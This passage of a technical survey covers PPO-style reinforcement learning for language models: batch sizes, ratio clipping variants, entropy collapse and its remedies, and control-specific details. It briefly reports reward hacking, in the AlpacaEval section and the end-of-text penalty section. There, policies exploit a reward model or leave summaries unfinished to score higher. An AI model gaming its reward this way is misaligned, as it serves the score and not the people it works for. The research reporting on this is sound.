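Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used PPO to train an internal Tencent model with 3 billion active parameters. Learning per response was about the same from 256 to 2,048 responses per update but changed at 4,096. The policy's gradient shrank as batches grew, but the critic's hardly did, so the best batch size for the critic may be different.

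These experiments measure the time to a fixed score, not the best score a run can reach. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (ScaleRL) estimated the best reachable score by fitting an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy as computation increased, which separates the ceiling from the speed of approach. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Larger batches learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. With small batches, accuracy kept rising on held-out problems similar to the training set but stalled early on other tests. ScaleRL's standard batch was 768 responses, and its largest mathematics run used a batch size of 2,048. A team with a small budget may therefore prefer a smaller batch than a team planning a very long run.

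### One ratio limit for a large vocabulary

When a recipe makes several updates per batch, the clip range of 0.2 from robotics suits text poorly. It lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so it never applies. The table shows how far each rule lets a token's probability move from its old value before the token's own gradient stops pushing it further.

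| Old probability | PPO, 0.2 | DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | DPPO, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008% to 0.012% | 0.008% to 0.0128% | 0% to 15.01% |
| 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.28% | 0% to 16% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 64% | 35% to 65% |
| 90% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 75% to 100% |

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to PPO's reliance on the probability ratio of a single sampled token. A standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the vocabulary. It also equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks $|\rho_t - 1|$ only for the sampled token, and that value can be far from the average.

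For example, if a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100, although the probability has changed by less than one percentage point. A fall from 99% to 80% is a change of 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the usual limit.

Ratio clipping can work with a large number of actions. OpenAI Five succeeded with the same clip range while choosing among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step. Language models add another difficulty, because mismatches between the software used for generation and the software used for training make the ratios of rare tokens especially erratic.

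#### DAPO's higher upper limit

DAPO raises the upper clip range from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. ByteDance and its partners introduced this change, called Clip-Higher, mainly to stop the policy from losing its randomness. When they added DAPO's changes to GRPO one after another, Clip-Higher raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%. Removing Clip-Higher from VAPO lowered accuracy by about 14 points, so its benefit depends on the rest of the training method.

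The change is small for a rare token, whose upper limit rises only from 1.2% to 1.28%. Qi and colleagues tested removing the limits for tokens with an old probability below 10%, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy random but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but performance later dropped as randomness collapsed. Removing both gave fast and stable learning, so DAPO, which loosened only the upper limit, may have needed to loosen the lower one too.

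In a 4-billion-parameter model, the clipped tokens included many numbers and mathematical symbols, as well as words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus" that often begin a step in an argument.

#### GSPO's ratio for the whole response

In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team proposed group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which clips whole responses instead of tokens. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, its ratio is

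$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\text{old}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

the geometric mean of the token ratios. The team argued that the unit of clipping should match the unit of reward, which is the complete response. Averaging over many tokens keeps $s$ very close to 1, so the limits are tiny, 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above.

The Qwen team compared GSPO with GRPO on a model trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. The model improved more with GSPO for the same amount of computation, even though GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens. GSPO also trained this mixture-of-experts model without a workaround that GRPO had needed. After an update, such a model may send a token through different experts, which makes token ratios jump, but the average over a response changes much less. In the independent ScaleRL study, GSPO also reached a clearly higher performance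 ceiling than DAPO's loss.

However, averaging does not remove the uneven treatment of rare and common tokens. Suppose only one token's probability changes in a response of 1,000 tokens. If it falls from 99% to 80%, $s$ drops by about 0.0002 and stays inside the limit. If it rises from 0.01% to 1%, $s$ rises by 0.0046, more than ten times the limit, and clipping removes the response's whole gradient if its advantage is positive.

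#### DPPO's limit on the change in probability

Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) limits the distance between the two policies instead of the sampled token's probability ratio. Computing the distance over a full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats all tokens other than the sampled one as a single alternative. The total variation distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* points out that this amounts to PPO with a clip range of $\epsilon/\pi_\text{old}$, which widens as the token gets rarer. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately performed about the same.

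The stability tests used the small set of 1,460 solvable problems that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* later adopted. Methods with no limit on updates collapsed, even at a learning rate of about one in a million, while DPPO reached nearly perfect reward. To find the cause, the researchers took an unclipped method and blocked only negative-advantage updates to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 50 percentage points. This alone prevented the collapse, although such updates never exceeded about 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 80 percentage points was too loose to prevent it.

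The tests also showed that the choice of old-policy probabilities matters. Many open-source programs recompute these probabilities with the training software and clip relative to the result, adapting an idea that Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman developed for control in 2022. When Qi and colleagues made this single change to DPPO, the mismatch with the generating software grew and training collapsed. Using the probabilities recorded during generation avoids the problem and saves about a quarter of the training compute.

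In five larger setups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's limits and ended with higher AIME scores. DPPO also improved results when the reward came from a learned model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons a 4-billion-parameter model won on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chat responses.

| Model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
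|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 59.4 |
| GRPO | 72.2 | 77.1 |
| DPPO | 79.9 | 80.9 |

These scores come from step 150. By step 450 the reward model's score under DPPO had risen from 51 to 70, but AlpacaEval scores had fallen. Limiting each update doesn't stop a policy from exploiting its reward model, and a method that raises the reward model's score faster may lead to exploitation sooner.

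Results conflict for methods without a trust region. CISPO, one such method, uses every token's gradient and only caps the ratio that multiplies it. Training with CISPO collapsed in Qi and colleagues' small DPPO test and in one of their larger ones, but ScaleRL chose it over both GSPO and DAPO's loss. Numerical precision may explain the difference. ScaleRL computed the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers in both the generation and training programs to reduce the mismatch between them, while the small DPPO test used 16-bit numbers to expose instability. The larger DPPO tests used GRPO and CISPO as baselines, so they don't show whether DPPO beats GSPO.

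DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further away. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) examines whether that ratio correctly predicts a rise in the overall distance, and derives a replacement test from the distance itself. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2026) describes PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one method that differ in how they measure the distance between policies and how they estimate it from samples. In its experiments, training was highly sensitive to both choices.

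Recipes from 2026 use different rules. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses DPPO for every method it compares, *GLM-5* keeps DAPO's limits in its loss, and Wei and colleagues drop a token only if the ratio of its probability to the recorded one is below 0.5 or above 5.

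## Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

Ratio clipping limits how far a token's probability moves in one round of updates, but over many rounds a policy can still become almost certain of every token. PPO's original safeguard against this is the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how random a policy's choice is in a given state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

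Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is roughly the number of options the policy chooses between. PPO subtracts $c_e H$ from its loss, so a positive entropy coefficient $c_e$ rewards the policy for staying random.

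### The record in control

OpenAI used an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for Atari games, Dactyl and, at first, OpenAI Five, but 0 for the simulated robots in Baselines.

The usual argument for an entropy bonus is that a more random policy explores more. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) proposed another benefit in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. They found that in some environments higher entropy makes the objective smoother as a function of the policy's weights, which can connect separate local optima and allow larger learning rates.

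Andrychowicz and colleagues tested two methods on simulated robots: a fixed entropy bonus, and a constraint that adjusts the bonus coefficient to keep entropy above a threshold. Neither helped significantly except on HalfCheetah. The threshold hardly mattered there, so they attribute the gain to the strong penalty applied before the coefficient had adjusted. They suggest that small initial weights in the policy's last layer already ensure enough exploration.

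The form of the policy may also limit how useful an entropy bonus is for robots. In Baselines, a robot policy draws each joint's torque from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is the same in every state. The distribution's entropy is $\log \sigma + 1.42$, so the bonus can only widen it in all states at once, not just in the states that need more exploration.

### The KL penalty as an entropy bonus

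OpenAI's early RLHF systems had no separate entropy bonus. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the KL penalty "acts as an entropy bonus", which encourages exploration and keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output. Expanding the penalty shows why:

$$-\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_\text{ref}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi_\text{ref}(a \mid s).$$

The first term is an ordinary entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$. The second favors tokens with high probability under the reference policy, so the policy stays random only among plausible continuations.

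That second term matters much more for text than for games. An Atari policy has at most 18 actions, so its entropy is at most $\ln 18$, or 2.9 nats. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.9 nats, and nearly all of the additional randomness comes from tokens that make no sense in context.

Suppose a policy makes a single decision in which ten options are sensible, and each has an expected reward 0.1 higher than every bad option. The policy that maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus $c_e H$ gives each option a probability proportional to $\exp(r/c_e)$. With a coefficient of 0.01, each sensible option is about 22,000 times as likely as each bad one. The sensible options then get 99.996% of the probability in a game with 18 actions, but only 59% in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, because there are so many bad tokens. A KL penalty with the same coefficient prevents this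 dilution. If the reference policy gives all the bad tokens together 1%, the optimal policy gives them less than one in a million.

Training stops long before reaching such an optimum, but the bonus pushes toward it at every token. A bad token also stays in the text and affects everything the model writes afterward.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reduces the bias toward random text by computing the entropy over a restricted set of tokens. A smaller set reduces the bias more but may leave out useful tokens.

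### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

Many recipes for verifiable rewards dropped the KL penalty, and with it the entropy bonus built into that penalty. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. In every run, the average entropy per token dropped sharply at the start and then declined toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and leveled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

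Two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, were enough to relate accuracy $R$ to entropy within a run:

$$R = -a\, e^H + b.$$

Accuracy thus rises linearly as the effective number of options per token falls. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy rises from 16% to 48% as entropy drops from 1 nat to 0.1. Reducing entropy from there to zero adds only 2 points, bringing accuracy to its ceiling of $b - a$, or 50%.

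Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm followed the same curve on one model, so the curve's constants seem to depend on the model and the data.

The fit is useful for forecasting, but it does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly and then level off, so a simple curve could link them even if something else stopped the improvement. The formula also associates higher entropy with lower accuracy, so it can't by itself justify keeping entropy high. Cui and colleagues limit the formula to training without entropy control and note that other researchers saw different patterns with different models or with data from other policies.

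### Why entropy falls

A language model computes token probabilities from its logits, $z_a$. Raising one logit slightly changes the entropy at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a\left(\log \pi_a + H\right).$$

Since $H$ is minus the average of $\log \pi_a$, the bracket is the amount by which a token's log-probability exceeds the average. Adding up the effects of small changes $\Delta z_a$ in all the logits gives

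$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a\right).$$

Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. A policy gradient update raises a token's logit when its advantage is positive, so entropy tends to fall when likely tokens have positive advantages.

| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
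| Rare | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

For example, if a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, its entropy is 0.33 nats. Reinforcing the likely token until it reaches 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, while reinforcing the rare one until it reaches 20% raises the entropy to 0.50.

A pretrained model's preferred tokens are usually good, so the covariance is usually positive. Cui and colleagues measured it while training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch. It stayed positive throughout, and its changes closely matched the rate at which entropy fell. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's confidence is more often justified. Yu, Li and Wu (November 2026) tested the formula on six training methods in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. Excluding one failed run, it correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between saved versions of the model in 95.5% of cases.

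The effect is concentrated in very few tokens. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1. The sum over those tokens is about twice the total for all tokens, because the remaining tokens have a negative sum that partly cancels it.

### Repeated updates and clipping

Part of the collapse comes from practices inherited from PPO, such as making several updates on each batch of responses. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of updates per batch when training a 7-billion-parameter model. With one update, entropy declined gradually and accuracy kept improving. With two or four, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps and accuracy soon stalled.

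Entropy collapsed whether the extra updates came from splitting the batch into minibatches or from reusing the whole batch. Because the noisier gradients of smaller minibatches could have caused the collapse, He and colleagues also ran single updates on equally small batches. Entropy did not collapse in those runs, which suggests that the cause was training on data from a slightly older policy. Collecting four times as many responses per batch while still making four updates did not prevent the collapse.

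Ratio clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) found that PPO's lower limit on the ratio raises entropy and its upper limit reduces it, even when the rewards are random. This is probably because the limits mainly restrict rare tokens, which the upper limit stops from becoming common and the lower limit stops from disappearing. DAPO raises the upper limit, which relaxes the restriction that reduces entropy.

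Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch, so it cannot explain a decline in entropy in that case. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several other explanations from recent studies, including updates to tokens with positive advantages and premature confidence at a few important decision points. The question is still unsettled, and all of these explanations could be partly right, because the covariance formula describes how any small update changes entropy but not what made the covariance positive.

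### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

The obvious remedy for entropy collapse is to restore PPO's entropy bonus, which Cui et al. and He et al. both tried with a range of fixed coefficients.

| Entropy coefficient | Cui and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Little effect | Entropy still collapses |
| 0.0005 | Not tested | Entropy eventually explodes |
| 0.001 | Little effect | Entropy eventually explodes |
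| 0.005 | Entropy stays stable | Entropy explodes sooner |
| 0.01 | Entropy explodes | Entropy explodes soonest |

An entropy coefficient of 0.01, which OpenAI had used in control tasks, failed in both studies. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable for Cui and colleagues but did not improve accuracy over their other baselines. The right value also depends on the data. With a coefficient of 0.001, He and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rise steadily on another.

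Skywork-OR1 therefore adjusts the coefficient during training. The coefficient starts at 0, rises by 0.005 after each step on which entropy is below a target of 0.2 nats, and falls by 0.005 after each step on which it is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target, so it switches off as soon as entropy passes 0.2, although the stored coefficient falls gradually. The entropy constraint that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested on robots worked on a similar principle.

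With four updates per batch, this rule prevented the collapse and raised accuracy, but entropy remained unstable. He et al. suspect that a bonus computed over the whole vocabulary raises the probability of many unintended tokens. They recommend the rule only for one or two updates per batch.

The bonus may add little when training makes only one update per batch. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with no entropy control, scored 69.2% on the 2024 AIME, 53.3% on the 2025 AIME and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The released 7-billion-parameter model, which Skywork AI trained with the adaptive bonus, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6% on the same tests. The two runs differed in other ways, but the similar scores suggest that avoiding old data, by making one update per batch, had already prevented most of the entropy collapse.

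In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, fixed and adaptive coefficients for the restricted bonus led to similar test scores. With the fixed coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training, and responses became longer and more repetitive. The adaptive coefficient kept responses shorter.

*EntroPIC* (2025) also steers entropy toward a target, but without a bonus. It proves that training on responses with positive advantages lowers entropy and training on those with negative advantages raises it. Its method adjusts the relative weight of the two groups. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) replaces the constant target with a planned curve, much like a learning-rate schedule.

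### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' own remedies act only on the few tokens that do most to reduce entropy. For each token $i$ in a batch, they multiply two deviations from the batch average:

$$\text{Cov}_i = \left(\log \pi_i - \overline{\log \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \bar A\right).$$

Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens for which this product is between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and excludes them from the policy update. KL-Cov keeps every token but adds a KL penalty to those with the highest products, the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the responses, not from a fixed reference policy.

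The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with eight updates per batch. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the averages cover seven tests.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with DAPO's upper clip limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

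Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both helped the larger model more. Cui and colleagues suggest that pretraining had given it more abilities that exploration could bring out. When GRPO's entropy leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov also kept entropy steadier than Clip-Cov. DAPO's higher clipping limit raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

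KL-Cov raised both entropy and accuracy, so the curve fitted to untreated runs no longer applied. Yet when Cui and colleagues varied the strength of their methods, they found no relationship between the resulting entropy and accuracy, and they leave open whether an ideal entropy level exists. The GRPO baseline used eight updates per batch, which He and colleagues' results suggest made it especially prone to collapse, so KL-Cov's gains might be smaller with one update.

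### Forking tokens

Entropy varies greatly within a response. After "17 × 6 =", a good model puts nearly all its probability on one token, but at the start of a new step it may spread probability over several reasonable continuations. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only about 20% of tokens in written reasoning have high entropy, and that these tend to occur where the argument could go in different directions.

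The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters using DAPO, computing the policy gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. They compared this with training on all tokens and concluded that the high-entropy tokens produce most of the improvement. The other 80% contributed little and may have held back the two larger models. This method selects which tokens enter the update, whereas critics and group averages are used to set how much credit each token gets.

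A uniform entropy bonus rewards uncertainty in the middle of a calculation as much as at positions where a decision matters. *PAEC* (2026) instead measures entropy only at those positions, and adds a penalty only when entropy there falls below a reference level from the start of training.

Other methods include entropy in the advantage, so that a token gets more credit when the model was uncertain. *STARE* (2026) warns that this can give too much weight to high-entropy tokens and make training oscillate. It instead reweights advantages according to how surprising each sampled token was. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reweights advantages, but according to whether a token's update would increase or decrease entropy.

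### When falling entropy is harmless

Some loss of entropy is simply learning. A model that has worked out how to solve a problem should be less uncertain about it. Yu and colleagues make this precise by splitting the average token entropy for a prompt by outcome:

$$H = p\, H_\text{success} + (1-p)\, H_\text{failure},$$

where $p$ is the success rate. Suppose successful responses average 0.3 nats per token and failed ones 0.6. If the success rate rises from 30% to 80%, average entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.36, even though neither kind of response has become less varied.

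Failed responses had higher entropy than successful ones at the end of all 12 training runs that Yu and colleagues analyzed. Failed responses might come mostly from harder problems, so the researchers also compared successes and failures on the same problems. The difference remained statistically clear in 10 of the 12 runs.

One study compared six methods for training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and two other entropy-aware methods, GTPO and EP-GRPO. The methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. With GTPO, entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training, but the models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. DAPO did better at the larger size, with 77.2%. For the smaller model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average over five tests.

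A model can score well on single attempts even after its solutions have become less varied. DAPO had the highest single-attempt score on MATH500 for the larger model, but with 64 attempts per problem it solved 92.6%, compared with 94.0% for KL-Cov and 94.8% for EP-GRPO. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy, and found that the range of strategies had narrowed at least somewhat in every trained model they could assess. Models that kept a wider range tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, but the researchers describe this link as exploratory, and they ran each method only once per model size.

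### Direct comparisons

Many remedies are supported only by evidence from the papers that proposed them, but several studies have compared more than one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether Clip-Cov needs its covariance calculation, using a control that drops the same proportion of tokens at random from those with positive advantages. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the widest range of approaches, but its fixed bonus uses a coefficient of 0.001, which had little effect in Cui and colleagues' tests.

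| Study | Remedies compared |
|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Higher upper clip limit, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov; fixed bonus and reference KL penalty in separate tests |
| He and colleagues | Fixed bonus, adaptive bonus, higher upper clip limit, fewer updates per batch |
| *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* | Adaptive bonus, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, entropy in the advantage, random removal of tokens |
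| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* | Fixed bonus, entropy in the advantage, training on high-entropy tokens only, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov |
| Yu and colleagues | DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, GTPO, EP-GRPO |

KL-Cov has performed more consistently than Clip-Cov, the other covariance method. It had the higher average at both model sizes in Cui and colleagues' tests. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Clip-Cov did best on the 3-billion-parameter model, but KL-Cov had the best average on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the Clip-Cov run failed. That run's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses reached the length limit without giving an answer. Once nearly every response failed, most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had any tokens to act on.

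He et al. tested the adaptive bonus and the higher clip limit on the same unstable setup with four updates per batch. Each improved accuracy, but the clip limit needed tuning. Upper clip ranges of 0.25 and 0.265 worked, while DAPO's value of 0.28 made entropy rise sharply and did not improve accuracy. Even with the successful remedies, entropy fell faster than with one update per batch and no remedy.

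## Control practices with no use in text generation

All the practices covered so far had some role in language-model training, though researchers later changed or dropped some of them. Many of the 37 details listed in the ICLR Blog Track post have no role there, because they solve problems that a pretrained transformer doesn't have.

### Observations

A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Baselines gives the network the last four frames. It also converts the frames to grayscale and divides pixel values by 255. The ICLR Blog Track team saw the KL divergence explode at the first policy update when they skipped that division.

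Robot sensors measure quantities, such as angles and speeds, on different scales. Baselines rescales each input using its running mean and variance, then clips it, usually to between −10 and 10. Andrychowicz and colleagues found the rescaling crucial on most robots but saw little evidence that the clipping helped.

A language model's input is a list of token IDs, which are labels with no scale to normalize. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, and normalization layers inside the transformer keep later values in a steady range. Frame stacking is unnecessary because the state already contains all the text so far.

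### Actions

The Gaussian distribution in a robot policy has a learned standard deviation, which starts at 1. A sampled torque can exceed the legal range, so Baselines clips it before passing it to the simulator but trains on the unclipped value. Andrychowicz and colleagues got slightly better results by squashing actions into the range with a tanh function, and performance on HalfCheetah rose by 30%. They suspect the squashing helped mostly by making the first actions smaller.

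A language model assigns a probability to every token directly. It needs no standard deviation, and no sampled token can fall outside the vocabulary.

On Atari, the policy chooses an action only every fourth frame, and the program repeats it in between. This saves time because running the game takes much less compute than running the network. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that skipping every other step also helped on two of their five robots. A language model also needs a compute-heavy network pass for every token, but it can't save passes this way, because repeating each token four times would produce nonsense. Methods that treat a chunk or a turn as one action simplify credit assignment, but the model still has to generate every token.

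### Network weights and memory

Baselines initializes its hidden layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which help signals keep their size through the network. It gives the policy's last layer much smaller weights, so that in a game every action begins with nearly the same probability. Reinitializing a language model's last layer this way would make it choose almost at random from its whole vocabulary and undo the benefit of pretraining. Only newly added parts, such as a value head, need initial weights.

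Some control policies use an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Baselines resets this memory to zero when an episode ends, and saves its value at the start of each batch so that training can recompute the probabilities used during play. A transformer has no such memory to reset because it takes the earlier text as input.

### Fixed-length segments

In control, PPO trains on fixed-length segments of play, which can end before the episode does. With two copies of a game and segments of 100 steps, it trains on steps 1 to 100 of both, then continues the same games with the updated policy and trains on steps 101 to 200. An Atari episode can last 100,000 steps, so waiting for the end would delay learning and take a lot of memory. An ICLR Blog Track post lists training on whole episodes as a common mistake in PPO code.

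Where a segment ends, the critic's prediction replaces all later rewards. If the last three steps earn 1 point each and the critic predicts 50 for the next state, the estimated undiscounted return from the first of those steps is 53. Estimates near the end of a segment depend most on the critic and are the most biased, so *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) discards them. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that performance fell sharply on some robots when they ran more environments in parallel, probably because this shortened the segments. A post on the ICLR Blog Track argues that total training time matters more. Brax, a fast simulator, can train similar robots in a minute with 2,048 environments and segments of only 20 steps.

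RLHF normally waits for complete responses. Apart from any KL penalty, a segment from the middle of a response contains no reward, so its advantages would consist entirely of differences between the critic's predictions, and GRPO has no critic. Waiting took little time when summaries had about 50 tokens, but reasoning models produce much longer responses. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of training time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when responses could reach 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

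### Pausing and resuming long responses

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, comes close to the control scheme. In each round, the method, T-PPO, generates at most 8,000 new tokens per response and trains the policy on them. Unfinished responses continue in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens in total. New prompts replace finished responses, so the batch size stays constant.

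T-PPO assumes that one more token would not change the value, so it uses the critic's last prediction as the value after the cut. The one-step error for the last token is then zero. With lambda at 0.95, an error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.6%, so the cut hardly affects most of the segment. T-PPO can also leave the newest tokens out of the policy update. The critic trains only on finished responses, using their observed rewards.

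Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, T-PPO scored 62% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 60% for VAPO. It matched PPO with 20,000-token responses in 60% less time. This 2.5-fold speedup equals the ratio of 20,000 to 8,000, as expected if the longest response determines how long each round takes.

Other systems pause long responses but wait for the final reward, so they don't need a critic. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) carries unfinished responses over to later steps instead of discarding them. According to *TAILROLL* (2026), Moonshot AI did the same when training Kimi k1.5, and verl offers it as an option. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours. It stops each attempt at a time limit, which it raises in stages, and splits the attempt into overlapping pieces with their own rewards.

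A resumed response contains text from more than one version of the policy. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) connects this to the general problem of training on old data. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes a correction for it.

Resuming also raises a problem similar to the one with LSTM memory. A transformer stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing the text for every new token, and a weight update makes these results out of date. *RLAX* (2025) describes two solutions. Magistral's training keeps the old cache, which saves computation, while the LlamaRL system recomputes it with the new weights.

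### Time limits in control

Simulated robot tasks usually stop after a fixed number of steps, even if the robot is doing well. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) recommends giving the agent the remaining time as an input if the limit is part of the task. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the program should bootstrap from the critic when time runs out, as it does at the end of a segment.

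Suppose a hopping robot earns 3 points per step and could continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, its state is worth 300 points. If the program treats reaching the time limit like a fall, the value target for the last step is 3 instead of 300, even though the robot hadn't fallen.

Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper with PPO in both cases. When the agent was told how much time remained in a 300-step episode, it learned to dive forward at the end to gain distance. With bootstrapping, it trained on episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

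Baselines nevertheless treats reaching a time limit as a real end of the episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this choice made no difference with limits of 1,000 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at the time limit brought significant gains, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, which Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested. The algorithm may explain the difference, since the bootstrapping formula in *Learning to Locomote* uses estimates of $Q(s,a)$, which PPO does not learn.

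### Responses that reach the token limit

A token limit in language-model training can be part of the task or just a way to save computation. If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer is a real failure. When the limit is fixed, the model can also infer how many tokens remain from the text it has already generated. If the limit exists only for training, a truncated response might have succeeded with more tokens, and Pardo and colleagues would advise bootstrapping.

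*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) tested that advice on a language-model agent whose episodes sometimes stopped for outside reasons, such as a system crash. Assigning these interrupted episodes a future value of zero led to faster learning and higher final success than bootstrapping. The paper's explanation is that a predictable, pessimistic error does less harm than an unreliable critic.

#### The end-of-text penalty

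Early RLHF gave a fixed score of −1 to responses without a proper ending. In summarization, this avoids relying on the reward model to score unfinished text and encourages short responses. Hugging Face observed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended properly and stayed under 48 tokens.

Even so, a policy could at first score higher on some Reddit posts by leaving its summary unfinished. For one such post, Hugging Face's largest reward model gave the supervised model's finished summary a score of only −3.4.

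Supervised fine-tuning has to teach the model to stop. Many programs also use the end-of-sequence token as padding and exclude all padding from the loss, which excludes the real end-of-sequence token as well. Hugging Face warns that a model trained this way never learns to end a summary, and uses a separate padding token.

#### DAPO's filtering and length penalty

With long reasoning, a fixed penalty can punish a sound argument just for being long. *DAPO* (2025) tested two alternatives. Overlong filtering excludes truncated responses from the loss, and it raised GRPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. The soft overlong punishment lowers the reward gradually as a response of length $|y|$ approaches the limit of 20,480 tokens:

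$$R_\text{length} = -\frac{|y| - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} \quad \text{for } 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480.$$

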